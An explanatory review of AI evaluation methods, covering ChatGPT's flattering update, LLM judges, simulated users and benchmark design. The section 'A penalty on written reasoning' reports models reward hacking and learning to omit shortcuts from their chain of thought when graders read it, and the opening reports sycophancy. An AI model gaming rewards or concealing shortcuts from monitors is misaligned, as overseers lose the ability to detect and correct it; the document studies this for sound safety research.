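The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that ChatGPT's memory feature made the flattery stronger. This is plausible because an assistant with stored details about a user's hopes has more to flatter, but confirming it would require running the same update with memory on and off. The effect of the ratings is also uncertain because OpenAI combined several changes in one update. To measure what each contributed, OpenAI would need to remove them one at a time.

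OpenAI has since said that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a release, and it has added an early testing phase. Giving testers' impressions more weight seems right after this case. But this is one case, chosen because the testers turned out to be right, so it doesn't show how often they have the same feeling about a model that causes no trouble.

### A penalty on written reasoning

In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at a task and make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model may write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts also accidentally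 penalised the model's chain of thought.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was "not part of any production model". During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

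For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it left 11 unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, it would have taken 126 at the end and left 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Hacking vocabulary fell much more than that, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it still acknowledged. Anyone who judged the run by counting such words would have concluded that the behaviour had greatly improved, when it had got worse.

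To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose a solution earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 0.8 points if the grader detects a shortcut. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and the grader can detect a shortcut from the code alone 25% of the time.

| What the model does | Expected score if the grader reads the reasoning | Expected score if it sees only the code |
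|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning mentions | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning omits | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

When the grader reads the model's reasoning, the model loses points for admitting a shortcut, so training favours taking shortcuts without mentioning them. If the grader sees only the code, training still favours shortcuts because they still earn points, but the model gains nothing by leaving them out of its reasoning. The reasoning is then more likely to mention them, so the developers can notice the shortcuts and fix the grader.

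In a similar Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which fits this account. This comparison is better evidence of a cause than any of the usage records, but it involves only two small runs, which Google analysed afterwards rather than designing them as an experiment.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A chain of thought can reveal shortcuts as long as training doesn't reward the model for concealing them. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi therefore argues that developers should train only on the final result, and never on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour. The thumbs-up ratings similarly became less useful as a test when OpenAI began to train on them.

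Concealment isn't inevitable, however. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier experiments disagreed about whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to monitor. In the invented example, the penalty would push the model towards honest work if honest attempts passed 90% of the time, because they would then earn 0.9 on average, more than a silent shortcut earns.

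*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes incidents at Anthropic similar to Google's accident and warns that they can give a misleading picture of current models. Developers might see bad behaviour and take it for an innocent mistake because the reasoning gave no hint of intent. If they then use the model's reasoning to start training the next model, that model could pick up the same habit. Evaluators who run a hint test on such a model would need to know this history, because a low acknowledgment rate could result from the training rather than from how the model reasons in general.

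Training an assistant to explain itself better carries some of the same risk, depending on what developers reward. If a model is penalized for mentioning shortcuts, it can avoid the penalty by writing less. Hase and Potts's training instead corrected reasoning that left out an influence. Even then, a model may learn to cite an influence whether or not it mattered, as Qwen3-8B did.

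## Studies that check the judges, simulated users and benchmarks

Many scores for context awareness and preference alignment come from a model that grades the assistant or plays its user. If the judge approves a bad suggestion, or the simulated user accepts an interruption that would annoy a person, the assistant's score will be too high. Hint tests of explanation faithfulness have a similar weakness, since using a different classifier can change how the models rank. Researchers check these judges, simulated users and classifiers by having people do the same task and comparing the results.

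### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest check is how often a judge and a person give the same verdict, but this is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose both grade 100 replies for whether they suit the user:

| | Person: suits the user | Person: doesn't suit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: suits the user | 82 | 8 |
| Judge: doesn't suit | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 replies. But each of them passes 90% of replies, so they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% even if they picked which ones to pass at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

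kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is 0.02 / 0.18 = 0.11, which is low because the judge caught only two of the ten bad replies. If good and bad replies were equally common, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

*AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a model judge to evaluate a smart-home assistant that runs on a small local model. The judge decides whether the assistant's actions suit an indirect command, such as "The room is too hot", or an ambiguous one, such as "I want to relax". Its agreement with human graders on 48 examples was high (a kappa of 0.834), but the graders were members of the research team and followed the same criteria as the judge. The result shows that the judge applies those criteria much as the team does, but residents might judge the actions differently. For example, a resident who wanted to relax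 might not have wanted the heater on.

The sample also included direct commands such as "Turn on bedroom light", which are easy to grade, and it was small. If about half of the examples were successes, a kappa of 0.834 corresponds to roughly four disagreements and has a 95% interval from about 0.68 to 0.99.

Agreement and kappa can also be calculated on different cases. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people 84.8% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.49. The correction for chance can't explain the whole gap, because 84.8% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, and the kappa apparently includes them.

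A judge that does well on one task may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on these chatbot answers but came 20th on a set of harder questions with objectively correct answers. A high kappa for general quality is therefore weak evidence that a judge can assess personalisation.

### Judging whether an answer suits the user

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) extracted facts about real users from their chatbot conversations and paired the facts with new requests. Three people and five models then judged, for 3,969 pairs, whether the fact should affect the answer. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.43 between two people and 0.60 between two models, but only 0.30 between a person and a model. Adding more model judges therefore wouldn't fix the models' disagreement with people, because the added judges would tend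 to agree with the other models.

The models marked too many facts as relevant: 40% to 60%, compared with about 20% for people. One small model marked "the user is a creative individual" as a fact that should change its explanation of the difference between a mode and a scale in music. Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026) describes how this can lead to a computer-themed holiday for someone who once mentioned being a software developer.

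Accuracy is a poor measure here, as it is when help is rarely needed. The reported scores imply that the majority of raters found about 18% of the facts relevant, so a program that always answered "irrelevant" would be right about 82% of the time, compared with 53% to 72% for the five models.

Zhang and colleagues also had people and models compare a personalised answer with a generic one, on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 strongly favours the personalised answer. People averaged 3.18, and the model judges averaged 3.41 to 4.02. People rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones. A developer who relied on the model judges would greatly overestimate how much personalisation had helped.

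The judges were better at ranking answers than at scoring them. Llama 3.3 70B gave the most inflated ratings, yet its ratings had the highest correlation with people's average, at 0.38. Zhang and colleagues consider this modest, but the people's own ratings correlated at only about 0.33 with one another. A fourth person who agreed with them equally well would reach only about 0.44 with their average, so by this measure the best judge was nearly as good as another person. The worst judge was far below that, at 0.11.

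Some model judges seem to reward the appearance of personalisation. Several gave higher ratings to answers that openly mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", while such mentions made little difference to people. Models that used these phrases more often also tended to reward them more as judges (a correlation of 0.90, though with only five models). Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely used them, rated answers containing them 0.39 points lower.

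Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *PersEvalBench*, planted specific errors so that they would know what a judge should find. In one scenario, a user first insists on something held online and later prefers a hybrid format. The judge reads the conversation and a reply, then decides whether the reply uses the history correctly, makes too little use of it or makes too much. Two people and several models judged the same 100 scenarios:

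| Judge | Finds too little personalisation | Finds too much personalisation | Wrongly faults a good reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, average | 94.4% | 56.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 1.0% |
| A program that always answers "too much" | 0% | 100% | 100% |

People were much better at noticing that a reply had ignored a preference, but no better than Kimi or GLM-5 at noticing that it had overused one, so the answer key may be more debatable for overuse. Across the whole benchmark, Kimi recognised 66.5% of errors and the trivial program 67.7%, and only the last column shows that the program is worthless. The two scores are close partly because a third group of errors counts as found under either label.

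The models also mislabelled 26.6% of the replies that ignored a preference as overusing the history. A developer who acted on those labels would make the assistant personalise less when it should personalise more.

Some judges of personalisation agree with people much more closely. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge reached a kappa of 0.80 with the majority view of computer science graduate students. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate phones, reports 0.94 for whether the agent completed the task as the user preferred. Both judges had easier tasks, because the first compared two answers side by side, as the students did, and the second worked through a list of criteria. Liu and colleagues found that models picked the better of two replies 89% of the time when they saw both, but gave the better one a higher score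 in only 63% of pairs when they scored each reply alone. A deployed assistant usually gives a single answer, so a judge that monitors it has the harder task of scoring that answer without another to compare it with.

### Order, model family and length

Asking a judge the same question repeatedly, as Lim and colleagues did, removes random variation but not bias. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time, yet it favoured one of the two positions on the page in 69% of comparisons. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this with four families of older open-weight models, and 55.4% of the verdicts reversed when the order changed, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Newer judges can be much less sensitive to order. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus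 4.6 showed almost no preference for either position.

Awuni and colleagues also measured whether judges favour their own family. A Qwen judge that often picks Qwen's answers may be biased, or Qwen's answers may be good. To separate the two, they kept the answers the same and changed the judge:

| Who wrote the answers | Average support from the same family's judge | From the other three judges | Difference |
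|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased toward their own model families. A naive comparison of how much more each judge supports its own family than other families gives 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, because Qwen wrote better answers. Across the four families, the corrected bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, which is enough to reverse a close comparison between two assistants.

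Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer does little to stop judges from preferring their own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, it removed only about 8% of that preference. Familiar text may be the cause, since the judges in Awuni and colleagues' study found their own family's wording easier to predict. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports the preference in five of six judges, but almost none in Claude Haiku 4.5.

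The evidence is mixed on whether judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and a judge's verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer of two summaries won about 74% of decided pairs, although it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. But a longer summary may deserve to win because it covers more. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from content by padding some answers and cutting necessary material from others. Three judges preferred the padded versions and a Claude model slightly preferred the originals, while all four usually recognised when something was missing. A judge that rewards padding would mark down an assistant that had adapted to a user who likes short answers.

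### Simulated users are easier to serve

In τ-bench, a simulated customer asks an airline or shop assistant for something like a refund, and a program checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

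The way simulated users write probably explains much of the gap. These are the shares of messages with each feature:

| Feature of the message | People | Simulated users (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Tries a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A simulated customer often opens with a full name, an email address and an order number, while a person may just ask for help with a return. When the simulated customer volunteers these details, the assistant doesn't have to find out what the user means, which is much of what a test of context awareness should measure. People also complained when something went wrong, while simulated users tended to suggest an alternative. These people were playing assigned roles, so customers with their own money at stake might be even less patient.

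Simulated users also generally rated the assistant more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of the assistant's human-likeness were higher than people's ratings of the same conversations by 55% of the scale's range. Its ratings for willingness to use the assistant again were also higher, but its ratings of task success were slightly lower. A developer relying on these ratings might conclude that users enjoy the assistant and that its remaining problems are technical, even though people found it robotic.

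It is hard to make simulated users more realistic just by instructing them. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulated user how real customers behave, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, because some habits became more realistic while others became less so. Training may work better. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that specially trained simulated users gave ratings closer to those of real users in tutoring and writing tasks. But the four specialised simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study were no closer to people than the best general models.

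An average success rate can hide errors in both directions. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shop tasks with success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100% for simulated users, averaging 50%. The average with Americans was close, at 45.2%, but people succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated users always failed, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated users succeeded 60% of the time.

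Task selection may explain part of the first difference. Each task's difficulty level is based on five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five about a third of the time. Some "impossible" tasks would therefore succeed in further runs even if the simulated user were perfect.

The simulation's errors also varied with the user's dialect. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated results were off by a weighted average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer who tested only with simulated users would see a single success rate and would not learn that the assistant served some people worse. Changing the model that simulates the user also moved the success rate by up to 9 points.

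These studies don't measure tolerance of interruption, because the customer always asks for help. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), people and models followed a student's reasoning through a problem and decided when to step in. People stepped in less often than models and later, typically about three quarters of the way through rather than a quarter. The models played the helper in that study, but a model that steps in early may also accept interruptions too readily when it simulates a user. In the study with 1,000 simulated personas, changing the model that simulated the users cut the same assistant's timing score by more than half. A direct test would interrupt people and their simulated counterparts at the same moments in the same task and compare how often each accepts.

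### Whose standard the judge applies

Zhang and colleagues' raters judged answers written for someone else. This problem is more serious when raters can't share the user's situation. "A car is parked on the right side of the street" is a good caption for a sighted reader, but a blind pedestrian also needs to know how far away the car is and which way to step. A metric based on how well a caption matches its picture would still give it a high score.

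Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, first asked six blind and low-vision people to rate descriptions for fear, usefulness for action, sufficiency, conciseness and overall quality. The participants wanted a short overview followed by details, with distances in metres or steps instead of generic warnings to watch out for cars. In a second round, participants preferred descriptions in that format. They also preferred descriptions that a person had edited, without knowing which ones those were. They disagreed about how much detail to include.

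Kim and colleagues used these findings to build an automatic judge, VL-Guide-S. They trained it on general datasets of human ratings and then on about 1,570 examples scored by GPT-4o mini, not directly on blind people's ratings. The scores in the new test set come from 25 sighted annotators, who followed criteria based on what the blind participants had said. A judge that does well on this set therefore agrees with sighted people applying those criteria.

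Sighted annotators can't judge whether a description would frighten a blind pedestrian, so Kim and colleagues replaced the fear criterion with checks for hazards and invented details. A description could pass both checks and still leave someone afraid to move. Recruiting blind raters for thousands of examples is impractical, but a few dozen ratings from them, kept out of training, would show whether VL-Guide-S matches their preferences better than an ordinary caption score does.

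### What benchmarks leave undefined

A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even if its judge scores every answer correctly. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks tried to measure abstract properties without a clear, agreed definition, and only about 16% used statistical methods to compare models. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the property, keep other skills from affecting the score, sample tasks that represent real use, report uncertainty and analyse the errors.

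AdaHome has one test of context and one of preference, and both show why this advice matters. The context test has 30 direct, 30 indirect and 30 ambiguous commands for a home with 12 devices. For direct commands, switching on an extra device is an error. For the others, the judge accepts any reasonable set of actions, so the definition of success changes within one test. Harmony, a competing system, switched on extra devices for 37.8% of direct commands but had the best score on ambiguous ones, 92.2% against AdaHome's 88.9%. The judge may have rewarded Harmony for switching on extra devices in response to ambiguous commands, although this counted as an error for direct ones. The gap between the two scores is also only one command in 30, which is too small to rank the systems.

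The preference test has 30 scripted eight-turn sequences in which the user's preference stays the same, changes briefly or changes for good. AdaHome kept a stable preference 87.5% of the time, returned to the old one after a brief change in 80% of cases and adapted to every lasting change. A competing system that adds past interactions to the prompt scored 52.5%, 10% and 30% on the same measures. Reporting the three scores separately is good practice because a program that always repeated the user's first choice would score 100% on the first two and 0% on the third.

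AdaHome defines a preference as which devices are on or off, so this test can't represent the preference of a user who wants the reading lamp on but dim. The scripts also treat repetition as the sign of a real preference, the same assumption AdaHome uses to learn. Real histories are messier, and Zhang and colleagues found that the share of model-extracted facts that raters questioned or rejected was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. In one typical error, the model concluded from a single translation request that the user was learning French.

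Replacing the judge with a program doesn't settle what counts as success either. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures. Some of those customers may have been happy because the assistant broke company policy in their favour, so neither their verdict nor the program's is simply correct.

A credible score should therefore come with the judge's name and prompt, its agreement with humans, the score's uncertainty and a trivial baseline. For AdaHome's indirect commands, the result would be 86.7% of 30 commands (95% interval about 70% to 95%), graded by Qwen2.5-14B with a published prompt and a kappa of 0.834 against the research team on 48 examples. Lim and colleagues report all of this except the interval, but they don't report a trivial baseline for these commands, such as a program that turns on the living-room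 light and heater whatever the user says. Running one would take little work and would show how much of the 86.7% depended on understanding the command.
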